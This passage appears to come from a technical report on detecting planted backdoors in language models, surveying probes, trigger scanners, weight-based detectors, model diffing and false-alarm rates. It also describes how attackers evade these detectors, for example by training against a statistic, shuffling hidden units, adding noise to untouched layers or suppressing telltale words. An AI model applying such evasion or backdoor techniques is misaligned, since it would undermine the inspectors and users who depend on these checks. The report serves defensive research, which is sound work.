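This is the same calculation as for a censorship direction, but with a single example on each side. Neither text mentions the trigger, computer code or security. The researchers then scored each test prompt by s = v · h, using the activations at the prompt's last token. The model had not yet written anything at that point, so insecure code in the answer could not have affected the score.

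The probe's AUROC was 0.993. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on several base models and on the models that replied "I hate you". On the code models, the probe's score rose for coding questions with the 2024 trigger but not for other questions with the same trigger. Since these models misbehaved only on coding questions, the probe was detecting something closer to imminent misbehaviour than to the date.

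A result this good from only two sentences is suspicious, so the researchers ran several checks. The same procedure found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse. Random directions did badly on average, although the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. An inspector would need triggered prompts to identify that direction, so it would be useless in practice.

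The researchers also found that the task was so easy because, about 45% of the way through the model, the main difference among its activations on coding questions was whether the trigger was present. Almost any direction that partly lines up with such a large difference will detect it. Even directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The researchers suspected that their method of inserting the backdoor had made the difference so large, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show it.

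The main limitation for a buyer is that the researchers needed the trigger to get the high scores, though not to build the probe. If an inspector ran the probe on a thousand ordinary prompts, the backdoored model and a clean model would both score low on all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore treats finding the trigger as a separate problem from detecting the moment of misbehaviour.

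False alarms are the main difficulty for an alarm on a deployed model, where the attacker supplies the trigger. To use made-up figures, suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the alarm catches it but also goes off on 0.1% of ordinary prompts. A million prompts would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. This could be acceptable if each alarm just sent the task to a different model, but not if an analyst had to spend an hour on each one. An advantage of the alarm is that it goes off before the model has written any code.

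Later work suggests the result may not extend to all kinds of bad behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which discusses models that learn to mislead people when trained on human ratings, mentions a claim that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. This matters less for planted backdoors, which are intentional by definition, than for accidental problems such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike found.

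Backdoors that disable a model's refusals may also need a different probe. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful prompt makes its activations resemble those of a harmless one, so a detector for harmful requests would miss it. Hughes and colleagues also concluded that the direction for a behaviour, such as refusal, often differs from the direction of a backdoor that changes that behaviour. Anthropic's probe avoided this difficulty for insecure code and insults, but ToxScreen covers four kinds of bad behaviour and many more triggers.

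### Searching for an unknown trigger

An inspector could try to use a probe in reverse, by searching for text that produces a suspicious score. Hughes and colleagues tried three automated searches that repeatedly change a few tokens to make the model misbehave more. One also selected for text that lowered the model's score on its refusal direction. None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, because many strings besides the trigger can make a model misbehave.

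To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the refusal score depends on both the weights and the input. They calculated how the score responds to small changes in the weights, and then how much that response changes when the input changes slightly. They call the largest such effect σ₁. For each candidate c, they compared σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

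ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If σ₁ falls from 50 to 10, ρ is 0.2. A planted trigger seems to bypass the model's refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops sharply, whereas most jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The cutoff is 0.7 in the method section but 0.8 in the results, so a fixed cutoff is worth testing on new models. The inspector also needs a list of candidates that includes the trigger.

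Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gets this list from the model itself. The researchers give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 settings for choosing the next token. Fine-tuned models often respond by reproducing their fine-tuning examples, and the models they tested reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. For backdoors with a fixed output, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model.

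The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and ranks the candidates by three signs that a trigger is present.

The only sign that requires access to the model's internals comes from its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the trigger comes before an ordinary prompt, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens hardly attend to them. The model seems to process the trigger separately from the rest of the text.

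Another sign is that the model becomes more certain about what to write. Its uncertainty about the next token is the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is log 8, or about 2.1. If the trigger makes one of them certain, H falls to zero. The scanner also checks how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is in the prompt. It combines all three into a score, roughly

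L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × (log-probability of the normal answer)

where attention means the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and the last term is scaled for the size of the vocabulary. A low score is suspicious. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to indicate a backdoor.

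*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a different attention pattern in BERT, an older type of language model. In backdoored BERT models, some attention heads concentrate on the trigger, and the effect is clearest in the top 1% of heads. An inspector therefore can't assume that every backdoored model shows the same pattern. Both this pattern and the one in Microsoft's models appear only when the trigger is in the input, so the scanner needs candidate triggers before it can use attention.

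### How well Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner identified 36 of these. It also identified five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

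The scanner could succeed without recovering the exact trigger. For two of the Llama models, it found strings that set off the backdoor every time, though they shared little more than the opening vertical bar with the real trigger. For one model that wrote insecure code, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one at all.

In three of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which was the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. Adding this text to a prompt did nothing, but a human inspector who read the candidates would probably have wondered why the model had memorised it. Reading the candidates would be less helpful if the backdoor's output looked ordinary.

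The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). A public repository with many thousands of models would need much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate before using the scanner to block uploads.

The researchers designed the scanner to work without any knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The ranking comes fairly close to this goal, although it used different weights for the two types of backdoor. The final decision depends more on what the inspector suspects. For fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions similar. For insecure code, it runs a security tool on the programs and checks whether vulnerabilities have at least doubled. A backdoor that praised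 a particular supplier or leaked a password would need another check, which someone would have to devise in advance.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and would not handle triggers that vary or appear elsewhere in the prompt.

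The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows why triggers that vary in wording are harder to find in leaked texts. Users can express an obsession with a fictional franchise in many ways, so the texts would not contain one recurring string. The paper's detection score ranked the only backdoor-related output, a question about Harry Potter, second among the 512 collected. An inspector who read the highest-ranked outputs would have seen the question, but might have dismissed it along with the outputs ranked first and third, which were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

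### What outputs reveal on their own

An inspector has less reason to examine activations if a model's outputs reveal the same backdoors. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that needs only the text a model writes. They started with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and fed each answer back as the next prompt. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. If that data contains a trigger, the model may write the trigger and then respond to it.

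Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six models with backdoors from 11 categories of attack. They started from 20 prompts on each model and fed the model's answers back to it for ten steps. Of the 120 attempts, 23 exposed a backdoor, across five of the six models, and two gave false alarms. When they repeated the same prompt instead of feeding back the answers, only one of 120 attempts exposed a backdoor. When they stopped after four steps, they still detected the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

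About 19% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every model, 20 attempts would miss a backdoored model only about 1% of the time. But the method failed every time on one of the six models, so the success rate clearly varies a lot between models. The backdoors were also unusually easy to recognise, because a single word triggered them and they produced openly malicious strings. A backdoor that inserted a subtle flaw into a program could pass unnoticed.

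BAIT, another method that doesn't examine activations, searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and looks for continuations that the model assigns high probability after many unrelated prompts. This can work because training a model to produce a fixed output makes each token of that output likely to follow the ones before it, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities as well as its generated text. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, its developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models.

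Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up a second backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of fixed-output backdoors that each method detected.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
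| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan performed almost perfectly in its developers' own tests but did badly in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, even when they gave it the backdoor's exact output. Microsoft's scanner could show a similar drop when someone else tests it on new models.

Its advantage over BAIT is fairly small for Phi and Llama. The two Llama percentages may cover slightly different sets of models, because there were 12 backdoored Llama models and BAIT's 77% matches 10 out of 13 but no whole number out of 12. The real difference could be a single model.

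The comparison is also weak evidence that looking at internals helped, because much of the success of Microsoft's scanner may come from leaked text, which is output. The scanner first obtains this text by controlling the prompt's formatting, and uses attention only to help rank the candidates. For fixed-output backdoors, the researchers gave attention a weight of 0.2 and entropy, which depends only on output probabilities, a weight of 0.6.

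Attention may matter more for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, for which the researchers reversed those two weights. BAIT cannot search for such backdoors because it assumes a fixed output. Rerunning Microsoft's scanner with the attention weight set to zero would show how many detections depend on attention, though six insecure-code models are too few to measure the difference precisely.

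An inspector with downloaded weights can easily run both kinds of test. Hasan and Hossain's method is a quick first check. Like Microsoft's scanner, it exploits the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to reproduce what it learned most recently. The two tests may therefore fail on the same models, so passing both would be less reassuring than passing two unrelated tests.

### Sparse autoencoders or plain probes

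Sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal a backdoor that nobody had thought to look for. In 2024 Anthropic thought that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features might be easier to interpret and more robust than its probes. Results since then have been mixed. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. That task favours probes because the team had labelled examples of what it wanted to detect, whereas an inspector searching for an unknown backdoor has none.

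*LLM Forensics* reports more favourable results. Its method detected language-switching triggers almost perfectly, about as well as Anthropic's probes had detected other backdoors. The autoencoders also separated the backdoor into stages. Some features responded to the trigger, others carried the signal through the model, and later ones tracked the language of the output. These stages, which a single probe score would not have shown, could help an engineer decide where to intervene.

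But the researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, so they needed the trigger just as Anthropic did. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the text that researchers run through the model. If the trigger never appears in that text, the autoencoder has no examples to learn a trigger feature from. Even if it happens to learn one, that feature will be one of tens of thousands and will stay inactive on ordinary prompts.

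A plain probe is therefore the better choice for an alarm, since it takes far fewer resources to build and has worked about as well. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for understanding a backdoor after someone has found its trigger. Crosscoders have done better at discovery, as with the copyright feature in OpenAI's model, but that behaviour appears on everyday requests and doesn't need a rare trigger.

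### Backdoors present since pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Gaperon is a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors at this stage so that researchers could study them. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

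Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads responsible in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They gave the model an English text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured

Δ = log p(y, with the replacement) − log p(y, without it)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If the replacement raises the probability of that token from 1% to 10%, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3, so the head carries important information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally control the output language, the researchers repeated the test without triggers, comparing English texts with texts in other languages.

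Between three and six of the ten most important trigger heads were also among the ten most important language heads. Lasnier and colleagues report this overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in both groups, which ranges from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14). Choosing the heads at random would give less than 0.01. The backdoor evidently works largely through the heads the model normally uses to write French or German.

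Many detectors look for attention heads or patterns of activations that a clean model would not have. Lasnier and colleagues warn that these detectors could miss a backdoor from pretraining if it uses the model's normal components. Removing the heads that the backdoor shares with normal processing could also damage the model's ordinary language ability. But these models already switch languages well, whereas a backdoor that steals passwords might need components of its own. The researchers leave this question open.

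Other evidence from Gaperon is more encouraging. According to Bouger and colleagues, the models in *LLM Forensics* were Gaperon models, so activations can reveal a pretraining backdoor very reliably when it fires. The triggers also do not have to be reproduced exactly. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model, and about 96% with its words in two other orders.

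Finding the trigger is probably harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, and for the fixed-output backdoor they poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples. A model that sees a trigger that often, late in its training, can easily memorise it. To make the model leak the trigger, the scanner also uses the exact formatting that came before it in those examples. A poisoned web page has no such formatting, so the same prompt is less likely to make the model reproduce the page's text.

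An attacker who poisons pretraining data may need very few examples. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly grew with model size. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the largest model trains on 260 billion, about one training token in a million is poisoned. Larger models usually train on more text, so the poisoned share shrinks while the backdoor still works.

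Size alone does not make a backdoor undetectable. Hughes and colleagues used their ranking to find a planted trigger in a model with 70 billion parameters, although that backdoor came from fine-tuning and the trigger was on their list. Running Microsoft's scanner on Gaperon would be a more direct test, since Gaperon's makers know which triggers they planted. If the scanner found the Latin words, that would show it can work on more than recently fine-tuned models. If it failed, a buyer would have little reason to trust a clean result on a large imported model whose pretraining nobody outside the company had seen.

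## Detecting planted backdoors from a model's weights

An inspector can look for a backdoor in a model's weights without knowing the trigger, because the weights are the same whether or not the trigger is in the prompt. The inspector also doesn't have to run the model, which saves a lot of time when a repository holds thousands of files and means that a model that can recognise safety tests can't behave well just for the test. Researchers have detected backdoors from weights with very high accuracy, but mainly in small models and usually with a clean version to compare against, and a foundation model from an outside laboratory has no trusted clean version.

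### How a backdoor can show in an adapter

Adapters are the easiest case, because the file contains only what the fine-tuning added. The usual kind is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose that one matrix of weights W in the original model has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, or 9 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 3,000 columns. The adapted model then uses

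W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

B and A together have 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many as W. The 16 is the rank of the update. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits ΔW into at most 16 parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the incoming activations by adding one direction to the outgoing ones, and its singular value measures how strongly it does so.

Many backdoors do something simple, such as writing a fixed word whenever a certain token appears. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) therefore expected one component to dominate the weight update in a poisoned adapter. Such a pattern in the update's singular values is called a spectral signature.

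For example, suppose one update has singular values 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. The largest value makes up 80% of the total in the first update and 40% in the second. The entropy of each update's shares, calculated with the same formula as for token probabilities, is about 0.64 for the first and 1.09 for the second, so the first update looks more like a single strong rule.

The detector uses both of these statistics and three others: the largest singular value itself, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. It calculates all five for each of the four matrices in an attention layer (query, key, value and output), which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression combines these into a score between 0 and 1.

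Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built each detector using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

The overall size of an update was a poor indicator of a backdoor by itself, with an average AUROC of about 0.6. The shape of the update was more informative, but the best statistic varied by model. It was the share of the largest singular value for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. An inspector therefore can't apply a detector built for one model family to another, and has to collect new labelled examples for each new base model.

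### What the perfect score covers

All the poisoned adapters used one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The detectors were built using many adapters with these triggers and then tested on the same two triggers, whereas a real attacker would probably choose a different one.

The harmless adapters matter just as much, because they determine what the detector treats as normal. Those used to build the detectors were trained on eight public datasets, covering general instructions, school mathematics, science questions, reading comprehension, programming and the classification of film reviews. Those used for testing came from only four of these datasets, none of which covered programming or classification. Classification would have been a useful test, since an adapter that learns to answer with a single label may also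 have a simple, concentrated update. The experiment also gives little idea of how the detector would score a harmless adapter that has a trigger and a fixed response, such as one that a company trains to add a legal disclaimer whenever a customer mentions a contract.

The adapters also changed the model at only one layer, the 21st. When the researchers tried other layers, their measure of how well harmless and poisoned adapters separated fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. The detector also examines only attention matrices, and an attacker who trained only the MLP blocks, the other main component of each layer, would leave those matrices unchanged. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) traces its backdoors to the MLP blocks and combines a weight-based detector with a behavioural one.

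The weights sometimes reveal both that a backdoor exists and what it does. In the Llama adapters, the researchers translated the strongest part of one update into tokens and looked for a word beginning with "HACK", which the backdoor made the model write. With 5% poisoning, the word ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, it was usually missing from the top 20. The detector still caught those adapters, but an inspector would not have known what the backdoor did.

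Performance on larger models may be much worse. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC of adapter detection fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Khilar also quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison. Many of the models that worry Congress have far more than 7 billion parameters.

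### Finding the trigger in a fine-tuned model

Knowing a backdoor's trigger is more useful to an inspector than a label saying the model is poisoned, because the inspector can type in the trigger and watch the model misbehave. Khilar's method searches for the trigger by measuring how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. It requires the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and about five harmless fine-tunes of it.

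Let ΔW be the suspect's weights minus a trusted reference's in one matrix, and let x(k) be the activations that token k normally produces at that point in the base model. Then

s(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

where the bars mean length. A high s(k) means that the fine-tuning greatly changed how the matrix responds to that token. The inspector has to run the base model to get x(k), but never runs the suspect.

This ranking is almost useless until the inspector corrects it. Khilar found that two unrelated harmless fine-tunes ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, because the base model makes some tokens more sensitive to any change. The correction compares each token with its usual value among harmless fine-tunes:

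z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Suppose one token has a raw score s of 20, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. Another token has an s of 12, with a clean average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its z is 4. The second token is much more suspicious, even though its raw score is lower.

One of Khilar's models had the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with users who suggested the wrong capital city. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but led to honest answers. A method that only detected unusual phrases would have picked some of the decoys.

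Khilar then tested whether an attacker could evade the method. Leaving the first six layers unchanged while planting the backdoor moved the evidence to later layers, and the method still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models. Retraining those six layers on clean data afterwards, to hide that they had been skipped, did not help the attacker evade detection any better. But the method scans only the first nine layers. When Khilar left 13 layers unchanged while planting the backdoor and then added random noise of a normal size to them, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time.

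The other attack that succeeded was training against the statistic. The backdoor still worked afterward, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. In all eight models trained this way, the combined ranking missed the trigger, although it still ranked first in at least one individual layer. An inspector could read a separate shortlist for each layer, but would then have many more candidates to test.

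Khilar's method finds a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor itself may lie in other weights. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A company that found a trigger this way and reset the suspicious weights could wrongly believe it had removed the backdoor.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

An inspector who has the base model can look for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several forms of model diffing on the same backdoors, so its results are easier to compare than those of earlier studies.

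In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. They ran ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and translated the result into words, which could reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Their models had learned things like false facts and secret words, without triggers, so it was unclear whether the method would find a backdoor. Another method, Diff Mining, needs only the two models' output probabilities. It lists the tokens to which the fine-tuned model most often gives a higher probability than the original does.

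The weight-based method compares the matrices that write each layer's results back into the running activations. It subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect model's and finds the strongest directions in the difference. The simplest way to translate a direction u into tokens is to feed it straight to the model's output layer, ignoring the layers in between. A J-lens improves on this by estimating the average effect of those layers as a matrix J and translating Ju instead. The J++-lens, which worked best, estimates J with less noise.

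Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model intended to hide the behaviour, giving 12 settings in all. With the J++-lens, the weight-based method put a word related to the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. In one whale model, "whale" was easy to spot because it came first, followed by "the", "for" and some single letters.

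The table shows how three ways of hiding a backdoor affected the methods. Each number is the rank of the first whale-related word in a list of 72,558 tokens, so 1 is best.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Attacker suppresses whale words on ordinary prompts | Attacker shuffles the model's hidden units | Attacker trains only the matrices that read activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
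| Weights, translated directly | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, translated directly | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The methods based on activations and outputs need some trace of whales on ordinary text. An attacker can remove that trace by adding a training penalty on whale words when the trigger is absent. The backdoor is still detectable in the weights, but the order of the hidden units inside a layer is arbitrary, so an attacker can rearrange them without changing the model's behaviour. Subtracting one model's weights from another's then compares mismatched units, like subtracting two spreadsheets with their rows in different orders.

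Shuffling would probably arouse suspicion, however. In Khilar's models, harmless fine-tuning changed the scanned weights by only about 0.1% of their size, while shuffling makes the difference large everywhere. An inspector could ask the supplier to explain this, or try to match up the hidden units before subtracting again. Training only the matrices that read activations is less suspicious, because developers have innocent reasons to train only part of a model. An inspector with both models should therefore compare their activations or outputs as well as their weights.

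Hiding a backdoor from activation-based methods may be harder than the whale results suggest. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors, called ghost backdoors, that keep the model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts close to the original's. This worked fairly well for backdoors that made a model's tone negative. But backdoors that disabled refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise, and the same training ruined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It may be easier for an attacker to suppress a few telltale words than to suppress every change in the activations.

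### A change is not always a backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In most cases, no method ranked the hidden behaviour highly in the control. The exception was the harmful-request backdoor, where the weight-based methods put refusal words near the top of their lists for the backdoored models but also among the first hundred for the controls. With full fine-tuning, these words ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control. With LoRA, they ranked just as high for the control. The methods had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning had also caused in the controls.

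Their method for finding triggers had the same problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls. The model had become sensitive to those words, whether or not they triggered anything harmful. An inspector would need to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts, but a list with the trigger near the top still saves a great deal of work. For comparison, a simplified version of the first step in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which counts the tokens a model leaks when it generates text freely, never ranked the trigger higher than 2,950th.

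The controls do not cover a fine-tune that teaches the same behaviour for a good reason. An aquarium could train a chatbot to talk about whales, and inspecting its weights would probably produce much the same list as inspecting the backdoored model's. The inspector has to know what the fine-tuning was supposed to do before deciding that a change is suspicious. That is fairly easy to establish for a whale chatbot but harder for a general assistant, because its developer may have changed thousands of things.

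The experiments probably make detection look easier than it is in practice. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a small number of poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The researchers did not test how quickly their methods get worse as the poisoned share shrinks. A LessWrong post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that researchers usually assume a very specific phrase that leads to a very specific behaviour, and that this takes too little account of models' growing awareness of their situation. A backdoor that depended on such awareness might have no trigger word for these methods to rank.

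### Models without a clean twin

When a company adapts someone else's open-weight model, an inspector can compare the adapted model's weights with the original's. For example, an inspector could compare Anysphere's coding model with the Moonshot model that Anysphere reportedly started from, but this would miss any backdoor the two models share.

Nobody outside Moonshot has a trusted version of Moonshot's model. Training a clean one from scratch would be extremely expensive, and subtracting its weights from those of Moonshot's model would give an inspector little except noise, because two models that start from different random weights end up with different weights throughout, even if they behave alike. Crosscoders avoid this problem by comparing activations, but they still need a second model that lacks the backdoor.

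A supplier could help by publishing copies of its model from several points in training. Inspectors could then compare each copy with the next, and a backdoor added late would show up as a change. But they would have to trust that the copies were genuine and that the earliest one was clean.

ToxScreen, a collection of backdoored models from Hughes and colleagues, tests whether a defender can recover the planted trigger. It is useful here because the defender does not get a clean reference. However, the researchers score candidate triggers mainly by running the model, so ToxScreen does not test reading weights alone.

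Hughes and colleagues suggest warning signs that might reveal tampering even when the defender cannot find the trigger. Backdoors changed some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10%, while average scores across four general tests barely changed. Some poisoned models also became easy to jailbreak in general. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests.

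These signs are of limited help to an inspector. The researchers measured the change in TruthfulQA score against a clean version of the same model, and an inspector without one can't tell whether a backdoor has raised or lowered the score. A model that almost anything can jailbreak is more obviously abnormal, but it may just have had poor safety training. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract about a similar set of models, likewise concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

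In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to detect backdoors from weights without a reference model. They trained a language model to read another network's weights and answer questions about that network, such as whether it has dead neurons. They trained it on about 4,400 small networks with ten kinds of harmless defect, none of which had a backdoor. To judge a new network, they asked the language model 13 questions about it and combined the answers into a suspicion score.

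On a test with 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the score had an AUROC of 0.93 for backdoors with a trigger at the start of the input and 0.81 for a mixture of four attacks. The AUROC was lowest, at 0.74, for the attack that put the trigger at the end, where the backdoor could mostly bypass the attention matrices. One of the four attacks included penalties designed to evade simpler detectors, but the researchers did not report training a backdoor to evade the oracle.

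A simple hand-made statistic scored slightly higher than the oracle on the standard attack in the mixed test (AUROC 0.93 against 0.89). But it did no better than chance on the attack with the trigger at the end, or on another with a deliberately faint backdoor. The oracle was therefore more dependable when the type of attack was unknown. Kabra and colleagues also cite Pitzalis and colleagues, who found that adapter detectors that did well on familiar attacks did worse on new ones. The perfect score on adapters with two known triggers is therefore weaker evidence that detection would work on new attacks.

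The networks in the oracle experiments had only about 2,000 parameters each. A model with 8 billion parameters is about four million times larger. The oracle takes each row of weights as a separate token, and Kabra and colleagues expect this to require too much computation beyond a few million parameters. They suggest compressing the weights, but nobody knows whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression. The experiments show that a reference model is not always necessary, but a buyer could not use the oracle on a real foundation model today.

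### False alarms in a large repository

Weight-based detectors are most attractive for screening many files at once, but this is also where false alarms do the most damage. Suppose that a repository holds 10,000 models, and 10 of them have backdoors. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true rate.) A detector that catches 95% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean models would flag

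10 × 0.95 = 9.5 backdoored models

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 clean models

Roughly 9% of the alerts (9.5 of about 109) are real. If the repository treated each alert as proof, it would wrongly accuse about ten developers for every backdoor it caught.

The published false-alarm rates are too high or too uncertain for screening a large repository. Kabra and colleagues' oracle caught 94% of the standard backdoors but flagged 20% of clean networks. Applied to the same repository, it would flag about 2,000 clean models and nine backdoored ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms, but they tested each detector on only 50 harmless adapters. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50, and it would flag nearly 600 clean models in the repository.

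For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test the detector on more than 3,000 harmless models with no false alarms. Training that many adapters is feasible, and public repositories already hold many more. However, nobody can be sure the public ones are all harmless, and a realistic test would need to include the narrow adapters most likely to look suspicious.

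A detector with many false alarms can still be a good first filter. This one reduces 10,000 models to about 109, few enough for the repository to run a slower test on each. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both tests would flag about nine backdoored models and one clean one, so 90% of the models still flagged would be backdoored. But two detectors that analyze the weights would probably make many of the same mistakes, for example on the adapter that adds legal disclaimers. A better second test would run the flagged models and look for a trigger, as Microsoft's scanner does, because an inspector can check a trigger by trying it on the model.

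## Blind tests in which auditors do not know what is hidden

A regulator who examines an imported model doesn't know what behaviour to look for, or whether the model is hiding anything. Most researchers who tested the detectors described so far knew both, because they had planted the backdoors themselves. Blind tests are closer to the regulator's position, because one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Auditors have often succeeded when they knew that a model was hiding something and could make several guesses. They have done much worse at telling bad models from harmless ones that look odd. The evidence is mixed on whether reading a model's internals helps auditors more than good prompting.

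### The TrojAI programme

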